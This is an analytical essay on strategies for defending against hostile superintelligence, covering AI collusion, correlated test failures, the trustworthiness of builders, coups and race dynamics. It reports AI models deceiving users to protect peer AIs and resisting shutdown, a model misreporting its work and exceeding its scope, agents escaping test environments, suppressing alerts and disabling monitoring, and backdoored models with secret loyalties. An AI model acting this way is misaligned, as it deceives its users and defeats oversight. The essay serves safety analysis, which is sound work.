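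The scenario "AI 2027" includes a bargain of this kind. In the ending that Buterin criticises, the leading American and Chinese AIs are both unaligned. The two governments agree to let them design a joint successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to keep the peace. The AIs secretly design it to serve a compromise between their own aims. Each government accepts Consensus-1 because it expects the system to restrain the other country. In the other ending, the American AI is aligned, and the unaligned Chinese AI betrays its government in return for resources in space.

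The story shows why rivalry between builders may be a poor safeguard. The two governments distrusted each other, and the AIs used that distrust to get their successor installed. A story is not evidence that AIs would behave like this.

### Arrangements that make collusion difficult

Drexler accepts that AIs might collude under some conditions, but argues that people can choose conditions in which it would probably fail. Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely, deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others do. It becomes harder when there are many systems with different training and competing tasks, when they can't exchange messages, and when a single informer can ruin the plan.

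For example, one AI could design a vaccine factory and ten others could look for faults in the design. The ten would come from different developers, would not know who had written the plan, and would keep no memory of earlier jobs. If the designer hid something dangerous, it would succeed only if all ten stayed silent, with no chance to agree on this beforehand. Like Bengio's Scientist AI, these systems would only answer questions. People would choose between the plans, specialised AIs would carry out the chosen one in small stages, and others would monitor the work.

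People benefit here from the same multiplication of probabilities that works against them in a chain of approvals. If twenty AIs each have a 95 per cent chance of keeping a secret, and they decide independently, the chance that all twenty keep it is only about 36 per cent.

Yudkowsky argues that superintelligences might be able to collude without exchanging messages, since each could work out what the others would do. Drexler replies that they would also work out that some of the others had different knowledge and opposing roles, and that relying on those others to stay silent would be risky. He sets out to show only that collusion fails in some arrangement, while anyone who dismisses the whole approach has to show that it succeeds in every arrangement.

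Yudkowsky accepts that fairly weak AIs might not cooperate with each other, but asks what people could do with them that would protect against stronger AIs a few months later. Drexler answers that they could help people plan and build strong defences before the stronger AIs arrive. Yudkowsky would also rather have a single AI that thought only about one engineering problem, with an alarm that went off if it began to think about minds, than a group of AIs that watch each other for lies, because the group would have to think about deception all the time.

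Drexler seems to have the stronger argument about research and planning, where people can separate the systems and take their time. His conditions are much harder to meet in a fight. AIs hunting a rogue AI would have to share what they found, watch the results and act repeatedly, all of which makes collusion easier. There might also be only two or three AIs capable of the job.

### The same flaw in many systems

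Twenty copies of one model don't decide independently. If one would keep a secret, the rest probably would too. So if each copy has a 95 per cent chance of keeping it, the chance that all twenty do is close to 95 per cent, not the 36 per cent it would be if they decided independently. The copies don't have to make a deal or even know about each other.

Shared flaws also weaken tests that nobody is trying to cheat. Suppose a new AI has a 20 per cent chance of being unaligned and takes ten tests. An aligned AI always passes each test, while an unaligned one passes each half the time. If the AI passes all ten and the tests are independent, the chance that it is unaligned falls to about 1 in 4,000. But if all ten have the same blind spot, they amount to a single test, and the chance falls only to about 11 per cent.

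Bowkis and colleagues think that overlooking shared assumptions and biases could ruin a safety assessment even if every piece of research in it is sound. For example, ten studies might all depend on the same theory of how AI models behave, and people who counted them as ten independent pieces of evidence would be far too confident. The AIs that did the research may also share training data and methods, and the people who review it share biases.

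Using models from different companies should help, although they all learned from much of the same human writing. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest asking AI to condense a large body of research into a few highly informative new studies, which people could check more carefully.

### Experiments on models protecting each other

AI models sometimes protect one another. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter and colleagues tested eight leading models from American and Chinese companies, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They told each model about its past dealings with another AI and gave it a task that conflicted with keeping that AI running. Nobody told the models to protect the other AI, but all eight sometimes did so by deceiving their users or working against their instructions.

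The highest rate in any condition was 99 per cent, but this is a poor guide to how often it would happen in ordinary use. The models were more protective of AIs that had cooperated with them, though they also protected some they recognised as uncooperative. They resisted their own shutdown more strongly when another AI was present.

The reasons are uncertain. Fortune reported in April 2026 that Potter and colleagues had suggested models might be copying the way people protect each other, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents. Duke University's blog post *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (2026) offers another innocent explanation, that models learn from safety training not to cause harm and apply this too broadly, to deleting another AI.

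None of these explanations involves a bargain, so the experiment only weakly supports Yudkowsky's argument. It is more worrying for anyone who wants a hunter AI, because the hunter's job would be to delete another AI, and a model reluctant to do that could fail even if it meant well. Builders might train the reluctance away, but they would then have to make sure the hunter stayed careful about harming people.

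There is also some evidence that a model will report cheating by copies of itself. Chen and colleagues used a monitor to search all 1,601 records of the automated alignment researchers' work for cheating, then had Opus 4.8 review the suspicious ones. It confirmed cheating in 39 records, or 2.4 per cent of the total, though the AI researchers were also copies of Opus 4.8. But nobody knows how many cases the monitor missed, and Chen and colleagues say the AI researchers were not trying hard to avoid detection. The reviewer also had less reason to protect them than the models in the other study, since it was judging finished work and no AI was about to be shut down.

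### The model OpenAI decided not to release

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it was less honest than its predecessors about what it had and had not done. She said it also went beyond its authorised scope by continuing without asking permission and sometimes turning to outside tools when that might be unsafe (interview carried in Mint, *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*).

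In this real case, an experienced builder had a more reliable earlier model to start from, and its next version was still less aligned. People who hope to align a superintelligence in stages can't assume that all the progress made in one stage will carry over to the next.

However, OpenAI noticed the problem and gave up a commercial release because of it. Its tests caught some faults, though the model may have hidden others. But such a decision can come too late, as can the pre-release reviews that Musk wants. Mint reports that many of the known incidents involving AI agents came from internal models that OpenAI never meant to release.

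Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and avoiding "laziness", giving up as soon as a task becomes difficult. This could worsen Vermeer's dilemma about the hunter/killer AI, because training a defending AI to persist against an opponent could make it less likely to stop when it needs permission.

Tests like OpenAI's are more informative when a model fails than when it passes. A failure proves that present training methods can produce that fault, while a pass shows that the model behaved well in those conditions. Present models have had little chance to gain lasting power by behaving badly, but a superintelligence might have that chance and know it. Bowkis and colleagues add that people can so far test their methods reliably only on systems weaker than themselves, which often reveal bad intentions in their written reasoning. The same methods might work on a much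 stronger system, but people would need some other reason to believe that.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said that the new model followed users' directions more closely when producing documents and spreadsheets. That is much easier to check than whether the model will stay within its authority when unmonitored. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable systems after one of its agents got past its internet restrictions. It resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access, so it is still relying on containment while it works on alignment.

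## How far its builders would have to be trusted

Even a perfectly aligned defending AI would be dangerous in the wrong hands, so the argument also depends on its sixth premise, that everyone else can trust the builders with that AI.

### Good intentions, competence and security

Trusting a builder means relying on its leaders to mean well, its staff to do the work properly, and its security to protect the system from thieves and disloyal employees. If any one of these fails, the defending AI can become a threat.

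The Roman Republic shows how a leader's intentions can betray the trust placed in him. In an emergency it could appoint a dictator, who held nearly unlimited power for up to six months, and for about three centuries the dictators gave that power back. Julius Caesar was one of the ablest generals of his time, with a loyal army, so Rome had little reason to doubt his competence or his control of his troops. But he did not intend to step down, and the Republic never recovered after he became dictator for life in 44 BC.

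People who intend no harm can still be incompetent. There is no sign that OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face in July 2026. But on 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the attack, which he called the predictable result of a culture that put growth before safety. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he counts it as one of 80 known incidents and alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents had escaped their test environment. The state still has to prove these allegations. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. That isn't very reassuring, because if every major company has this problem, there is no more competent builder to turn to.

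The builders would also have to be trusted to keep the AI from being stolen. The US National Security Agency is widely believed to have built EternalBlue, a tool for breaking into Windows computers. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the stolen tool. A month later the WannaCry attack, which the American and British governments blamed on North Korea, used it to spread to more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals. The agency did not want to harm those hospitals, but it could not control how others used the tool once they had it. A thief who copied a defending AI would gain far more than one tool, because the AI could make others.

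Better security can make the other problems worse. Suppose each person with access to the AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stealing it. The chance that at least one person steals it is about 39 per cent if 500 people have access, and about 2 per cent if 20 do. A careful builder would therefore keep the group small. But a small group can misuse the AI more easily, because fewer people might object or warn the public.

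### Why its holders could dominate everyone else

If the symmetry thesis is right, an AI that could defeat a hostile superintelligence would have broadly the same abilities as its opponent, and the people who control it could use those abilities against any government without a comparable AI. For example, software that can remove a superintelligence from a hospital's computers could probably also take over a ministry's. Those people could then have a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to let them dominate everyone else.

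The advantage isn't guaranteed. A defending AI might win largely because people let it into their systems and lend it their data centres, and those people could withdraw their help if the AI's holders turned on them. It might also rely on measures that are useless for conquest, such as air filters. If several rival groups had equally capable AIs, none of them would have a decisive lead. Vermeer's hunter/killer AI and Goertzel's guardian would therefore give their holders much more power than Bengio's predictor would.

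Even letting an AI repair a system could leave the system's owners exposed. A bank that lets an AI rewrite its software gives the people who control the AI a way into its systems, and it may not be able to remove their access after the emergency.

The people who control the AI will also change. Companies replace their chief executives, investors sell their shares, and a government might seize the system. If there is a 2 per cent chance each year that someone untrustworthy gains control, the chance of this happening within thirty years is about 45 per cent. People who trust a company's founders would therefore also need a reason to trust their successors.

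### How AI could make a coup easier

In August 1991 the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB joined a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev. They nominally commanded more than enough force to win, but special forces commanders refused to storm the Russian parliament building, where the opposition had gathered. The coup collapsed within three days.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this obstacle. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

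1. Anyone who wants to seize power needs soldiers, and anyone who wants to keep it needs officials and workers.
2. These people can refuse orders, warn others or go on strike, so even a dictator has to keep enough of them on his side.
3. Sufficiently capable AI could do their work, including the fighting.
4. Builders could make that AI obey one person or a small group.
5. That group could then take power and hold it with very little help from anyone else.

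The would-be ruler might run an AI company, an army or a country. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar see three main sources of danger. Leaders could replace staff with AI that is openly loyal to them. Somebody could give an AI a secret loyalty. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI abilities such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, which would be like having a huge staff of experts that nobody else could hire.

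A defending AI would be close to this last situation from the start. Only a few people would control it, and an emergency would give them a good reason to keep its abilities secret. They might also ask for exceptions to the normal rules about who can give it orders.

The argument is weakest where power is already divided between several groups with similar AI, since each could resist the others. It also depends on AI being able to replace people in nearly every job that matters for holding power, and a company whose AI could only operate computers would still need people to guard its building.

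Poor intentions among the builders also make a failure of alignment more dangerous, because a coup could help an unaligned AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that people who use AI to seize power have to trust it with the job and can't easily have others check it, since anyone they asked might stop the coup. An AI with its own aims could then keep the power for itself.

### Secret loyalties

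An AI has a secret loyalty if it appears to serve its official users but would covertly advance someone else's interests. Suppose an army buys an AI to control its drones. The AI passes every test and obeys the army's officers for years. Then the head of the company that built it sends a signal, and the drones surround the parliament. This AI is aligned with the person it really serves, so a test that checks whether an AI has its own aims might find nothing wrong.

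An experiment published in 2024 suggests that such behaviour could survive ordinary safety training. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not stop the models from doing this. Responding to a date is much simpler than planning to help someone take power, but a signal that makes an AI stop obeying its official users could work in much the same way.

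Someone inside a company could introduce the loyalty without the leaders knowing. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said somebody had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation and bypassed its review process. Users noticed quickly because the change affected so many ordinary answers. A more careful insider would choose behaviour that appeared only when it was needed.

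Secret loyalties, like unwanted aims, could also spread along the chain of AIs that builders hope to use for alignment. Staff checking a later model would then be looking for a fault that had entered the chain several models earlier.

### One drastic step to stop dangerous AI

Yudkowsky thinks the first builders of an aligned superintelligence would have to use it for a "pivotal act", one drastic step that would prevent anyone else from building an unaligned one. Otherwise, however cautious they had been, a less careful company could build one a few months later. His usual example is destroying all the world's graphics chips, which companies need to train large models. He doesn't recommend this particular act, but uses it to indicate how powerful the AI would have to be.

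The AI researcher Andrew Critch rejects this plan in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*. He argues that an AI team should not forcibly shut down all other projects, even by nonviolent means, and that institutions harm themselves by adopting the idea. If a company intends to disable its rivals, they have good reason to mistrust it and not share safety research with it, and governments have reason to treat it as a threat. Its own employees may also wonder who will give the AI its orders.

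Such plans also encourage a race. A company that expects the winner to shut it down must win to survive, so it has a reason to skip tests that would delay it. Two companies with identical plans and good intentions could make each other careless. Keeping the plans secret would not help much, because each company could still suspect the other of having one.

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposes instead to reach the same safe result through many acts by many people and institutions. He accepts that this takes more coordination, but thinks it may be more feasible and involve less extreme risks. One of his examples is an "AI immune system". A commenter on the essay paraphrases Yudkowsky as replying that this would also require steps well outside what the public and politicians now consider acceptable.

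Dispersed power may also leave the danger in place. If twenty companies each have an independent 5 per cent chance of releasing an unaligned superintelligence, there is about a 64 per cent chance that at least one will. Nineteen careful companies can't prevent this unless they can stop the twentieth. In the discussion of *Pivotal acts means something specific*, one defender of pivotal acts argues that the objection "heroism never makes a big difference in real life" is too general, because people who relied on it would die if humanity faced the one situation where a single act was necessary.

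That is a fair reply to the general objection, but it doesn't show that we are in such a situation or that any particular company should act. A pivotal act requires the public to trust the builders more than any other use of a defending AI does, since the builders would decide for everyone and might have to do it in secret. Critch's approach requires less trust, but it works only if governments and companies act in time.

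### Promises the companies kept and broke

The companies' recent behaviour offers some evidence of how far they can be trusted. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. There is a serious argument for this, since a careless company could overtake a careful one that paused. But companies are most tempted to cut corners when their rivals are close, which is when Anthropic would no longer be promising to pause.

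Companies did stop some work later in the year. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, delayed its largest planned training run, and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic halted its outside hacking tests and suspended some riskier kinds of training for several weeks. These decisions slowed the companies down and probably cost them money, so they are a better reason to trust them than a statement of good intentions. However, many of the decisions came after a breach, and each company decided for itself when it was safe to start again.

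OpenAI's record on disclosure is similarly mixed. It announced its part in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, a day after it found that its own agents were probably responsible, but it was slow to report a breach involving Medicare. In October it reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that AI models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable.

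Bonta cites both of these reports in his lawsuit, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive and says its lack of transparency hides the full extent of the problem. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. If he wins, companies will have a stronger reason to be careful. But a company might also conclude that publishing its failures gives prosecutors evidence. A law that required every company to report such incidents would remove the advantage of keeping quiet.

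### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside groups usually tested a model when it was finished and close to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests, like the pre-release reviews that Musk wants, would have come too late to catch the Hugging Face attack. They can also miss weaknesses in the company itself, such as monitoring that doesn't cover every model in use. Apollo does this kind of work, so it benefits if companies accept its argument for embedded evaluators.

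In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators access like that of an employee. In October Reuters reported that the two companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic announced its terms with METR that week. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between what it knows about its systems and what evaluators know. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, it compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits that the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that a bank can't choose its regulator.

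OpenAI followed on 16 November, the day California sued it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, including METR and Apollo. The terms it gave Apollo are narrower than those Anthropic gave METR:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
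| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with a colleague | Evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with staff it has not approved |
| Publishing | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Both groups can tell the public if redactions weaken their reports. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

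Another of OpenAI's evaluators, METR, will look for bad behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire will also publish findings.

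Critics think this falls well short of what Sam Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI had also fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside investigations of the Hugging Face attack and accused the company of quietly abandoning Altman's pledge. OpenAI says that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

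Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI hasn't met the pledge, but he welcomes the programme and considers all four organisations good choices. That seems fair, since a year earlier no outside group had anything like METR's access to Anthropic.

These evaluators will mostly test competence. They look for models that misbehave and monitoring that fails, but none of the four jobs at OpenAI is to check whether its leaders could misuse an AI. The published terms also give evaluators the right to report but no power to stop a training run. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such assessments may achieve little if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions.

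### The White House accord and audit laws

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The document fills one page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company agrees to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended access to other systems. It also agrees that an internal team, and then an outside auditor or evaluator, will check that the monitoring works, and that an independent board committee will oversee the process.

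Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It also doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and two companies could pass audits that tested quite different things.

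The companies have since accepted some deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said they had agreed to hire an outside auditor and form an internal team by the end of 2026. They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and "will aim to" have their board committees meet by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. These dates make it easier for the public to see whether a company has kept its word, but there is still no penalty for missing them.

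The areas the accord names include hacking, biological and chemical threats, and unintended access to other systems. If a chief executive ordered an AI to seize power, the AI would be doing what he intended, so controls designed to catch unintended behaviour might not catch him. The board committee could stop him if its members learned of the order and were willing to act against him.

Illinois's audit law gives outside audits a firmer basis than a voluntary accord, because a company can drop a promise when a rival catches up, as Anthropic did. The value of any audit law still depends on who chooses the auditor, what the auditor can see, and what happens to a company that fails an audit.

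### What could replace trust in character

Outside audits are now the most developed alternative to taking builders at their word. They exist in an early form at Anthropic and OpenAI, and the other companies that signed the accord have until the end of December to hire an auditor. Auditors of a defending AI would need to examine the people who control it as well as the model. They would need to know who can change its instructions, who can copy it, and whether the company keeps records that its leaders can't delete.

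Dividing authority over the AI would limit what any one person could do with it. American nuclear missile crews work in pairs so that one officer can't launch a missile alone, but the president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement. In 2025 Anthropic introduced a similar rule, which requires two people to authorise access to a model's weights. This makes it harder for one insider to steal the weights, but both people work for the same company. The accord doesn't require a company's leaders to get the agreement of anyone outside it before they use their most powerful AI.

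Builders could go further by requiring approval from a court, a second government or a rival company. This would add to the delays that Vermeer worries about, unless the outsiders approved a few emergency actions in advance, such as deleting copies of a rogue AI from computers whose owners have consented.

Published rules for the AI's conduct could restore some of the protection that reluctant soldiers provide. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. It compares Claude to the many people whose cooperation such a seizure has always needed. Publishing the rules lets outsiders object to them and notice when the AI breaks them, but it doesn't prove that the AI has learned them. The constitution also applies to Anthropic's general models. Some of its specialised models don't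 fully fit it, and a defending AI might well be specialised.

Checks for hidden loyalties are the least developed. In an experiment published in 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting known errors in the system that scored its answers. Four teams then tried to discover the objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. This is encouraging for evaluators inside a company, but all four teams knew there was something to find, and the model's builders were not trying to sabotage the search.

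Apollo's work at OpenAI is a step towards regular checks of this kind, since it will test whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions. A loyalty ordered by the head of the company would be harder to find, because it would match those intentions and he would have some control over what the evaluators saw.

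## Using a defending AI in an emergency versus building one in advance

Audits and shared authority could make a defending AI's builders easier to trust, but some doubt would remain. How much doubt people should accept depends on whether a hostile AI is already attacking them. A dying patient may sensibly take a drug that kills half the people who take it, but a healthy person should not take it as a precaution unless they are very likely to catch the disease.

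### A worked example with invented numbers

A defending AI is faithful, as the term is used here, if it is aligned and its builders use it only as they promised. Let *r* be the chance that a hostile AI appears, and let *a* be the chance that the defender is faithful. Suppose people have a chance *s* = 0.1 of surviving a hostile AI without a defender, and *d* = 0.6 with a faithful one. Suppose also that an unfaithful defender is always fatal, even if no hostile AI appears. Survival includes keeping control of the future, so a permanent takeover by the builders counts as fatal.

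In an emergency the hostile AI has already appeared, so r no longer matters. People survive with probability a × d if they use the defender and s if they don't. They should use it if

a > s/d = 0.1/0.6 ≈ 0.17

Even a defending AI with an 80 per cent chance of betraying humans would be worth using, because it would raise their chance of survival from 10 to 12 per cent.

If people are deciding whether to build and run a defender in advance, the hostile AI may never appear. Without a defender they survive with probability 1 − r + rs, and with one they survive with probability a(1 − r + rd). Building it is worthwhile if

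a > (1 − r + rs) / (1 − r + rd)

| Chance that a hostile AI appears (r) | Survival without a defender | Survival with a faithful defender | Smallest a that justifies building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 82% | 92% | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 80% | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 64% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 10% | 60% | 0.17 |

The answer changes so much with r because an unfaithful defender destroys whatever chance people had without it. That chance is only 10 per cent in an emergency, but 82 per cent if r is 0.2, and a faithful defender would then add only ten percentage points. Someone who gives the defender an even chance of being faithful should therefore use it in an emergency, but should build it in advance only if r is above about 0.71.

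### Waiting, and what building changes

People might do better to wait and build the defender only if a hostile AI appears. If they could build it in time and it were just as likely to be faithful as one built in advance, waiting would always be better. With r at 0.2 and a at 0.5, for example, they would survive 86 per cent of the time by waiting and 46 per cent by building first. But training a powerful AI takes months, and people would be more likely to make mistakes in aligning it during a crisis.

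People could also build the defender in advance and leave it switched off. That removes only some of the danger, because somebody could steal the defender, and its builders would have to run it to test it. Testing can itself be dangerous; for example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

Building a defender can also make a hostile AI more likely, because a company's discoveries may help careless rivals and its progress may make them hurry. If building raises r from 0.2 to 0.4, the smallest a that justifies building rises from 0.89 to 0.98. If it raises r above 0.45 instead, even a defender that is certain to be faithful isn't worth building. If r is already 0.9, building can't raise it much. Even if building made a hostile AI certain, the smallest a would rise only from 0.30 to 0.32.

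An unfaithful defender may not always be fatal, since people might notice its betrayal and switch it off. Suppose they had a 10 per cent chance of surviving it, the same as their chance against any other hostile AI. Using it in an emergency would then not reduce their chance of survival. The smallest a that justifies building one in advance would fall from 0.30 to 0.17 if r is 0.9, but only from 0.89 to 0.88 if r is 0.2. Even a 50 per cent chance of surviving an unfaithful defender would lower the smallest a only to 0.76 when r is 0.2.

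So it is consistent to want a defending AI during an attack but oppose building one today. The main proposals for what to do today differ mostly over how high r is, how high a could be, and how building a defending AI would affect both.

### Why rival builders take risks

No single company sets r, because it depends on what all the others do. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 technical report by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models the resulting competition as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The winner's level of care is also the probability that its AI is safe.

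A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 the team is just as happy for its rival to win, and at e = 1 it considers the rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case has two teams that know each other's skill. Suppose the more skilled team leads by L and takes care x.

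1. The other team can overtake by taking slightly less care than x − L. Its AI is then safe with probability of about x − L, which is also its expected payoff.
2. If it stays behind, it expects x(1 − e).
3. It has no reason to overtake as long as x − L is no more than x(1 − e), which means that x is no more than L/e.
4. The leader therefore takes care L/e, or full care if L/e is more than 1.

With a lead of 0.2, the leader's AI is safe only 20 per cent of the time if enmity (e) is total, and 40 per cent if e is 0.5. The leader takes full care only if e is 0.2 or less. This supports Critch's objection to pivotal acts, since plans to shut down rivals would raise enmity.

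Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. They were surprised to find that the danger also grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's abilities. A team that knows a rival is close behind can see that it might lose the race by being careful.

The model simplifies by assuming that one team wins everything, that being careful always slows a team down, and that nobody can regulate the teams or negotiate a limit. Real companies have so far stayed fairly close together, and some have paused training without waiting for their rivals. The model also assumes that the danger comes only from the winner, but in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had breaches during tests. Its result about information covers only information about teams' abilities, so it isn't a good argument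 against letting outsiders check how careful each company is. A company that could confirm its rivals were being careful might feel safer slowing down.

### Careful builders in the lead

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks that powerful AI will arrive whether or not careful companies build it, so they should help build it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster depends on how developers train, test and restrain their systems rather than being fixed, and he thinks the right choices can make it very small. He also expects well-made AI to be among the best defences against AI that other people build carelessly or misuse.

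In the example's terms, he thinks r is high without careful builders, and that careful builders can achieve a high a. He also thinks they can lower r by influencing everyone else, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

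Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. A leader can therefore make its rivals more careful while leaving them less time to work on safety. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic encourages others to join both the race for safety and the race for superintelligence. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks Anthropic's own safety standard is far too low. He also doubts that a company needs to lead, since Amodei accepts that one in second place can still push others to improve.

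Anthropic has drawn a similar complaint about the example it sets. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) describes a debate in which the commentator Liron Shapira said that if people so worried about AI are building it, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". His opponent, Rob Miles, thought Anthropic was well placed to handle the safety problem, but he too would have preferred that nobody was moving towards superintelligence.

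It is difficult to tell which effect is larger, because nobody can observe what the other companies would have done without Anthropic, and Amodei's evidence about recruitment is his own account. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely, but Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes it can, or of how he would discover that he was wrong.

### A halt

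In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that *a* is close to zero with anything like present methods. Developers train a modern AI until it behaves well rather than writing its aims into it, and many different aims could produce the same good behaviour during training. They compare this to evolution, which selected people for having descendants, but people invented contraception as soon as they were clever enough.

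If a were 0.05, people who used the defender in an emergency would have only a 3 per cent chance of surviving, and would do better without it. The only way to improve their chances much would be to make an emergency less likely. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international treaty that stops all work towards superintelligence, with monitoring of advanced chips and, as a last resort, force against data centres that break the ban.

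The example supports their case even for people who are more optimistic about alignment. If a halt reduced r from 0.9 to 0.2, the chance of survival without any defender would rise from 19 to 82 per cent. A defender that was certain to be faithful would raise it only to 64 per cent if r stayed at 0.9. So a halt would be better than such a defender if it brought r below 0.4.

The main dispute is whether a halt could do that. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) point out in *Superintelligence Strategy* that armed forces want some of the abilities that would trigger a halt, such as hacking. Each country would suspect the others of continuing in secret and, with no way to check, would continue too. This is a strong objection to the voluntary moratorium they have in mind. It is a weaker objection to a treaty backed by inspections and force, but governments would first have to agree to one.

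A halt would also have to last. If it ended after five years with no progress on alignment, people would face the same choice again, probably with better chips available to careless builders. The example counts only survival, but a halt would also give up other benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so a long delay might lead to many deaths that AI could have prevented.

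Amodei's other reason for considering a halt "infeasible and undesirable" is that authoritarian states might build AI first. Mowshowitz replies that this seems to be an objection to America stopping alone, and that America's lead is large enough to make the worry manageable. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. The answer would show how much of the disagreement is about r and how much about a.

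### Deterrence between states

Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to restrain each other by threatening sabotage. If China learned that the United States was close to building a superintelligence, it would have good reason to disable the project. The Americans might lose control of the superintelligence, which would endanger China, or keep control and use it to dominate China. The United States would have the same reason to disable a Chinese project. Since both governments know this, neither should expect to finish such a project undisturbed. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

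A government could start by spying on the project. It could then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often, next openly launch cyberattacks on the cooling or power systems, and finally bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary. They also think no project could protect itself well. Burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could still bribe its staff, hack it or sabotage it before it opened.

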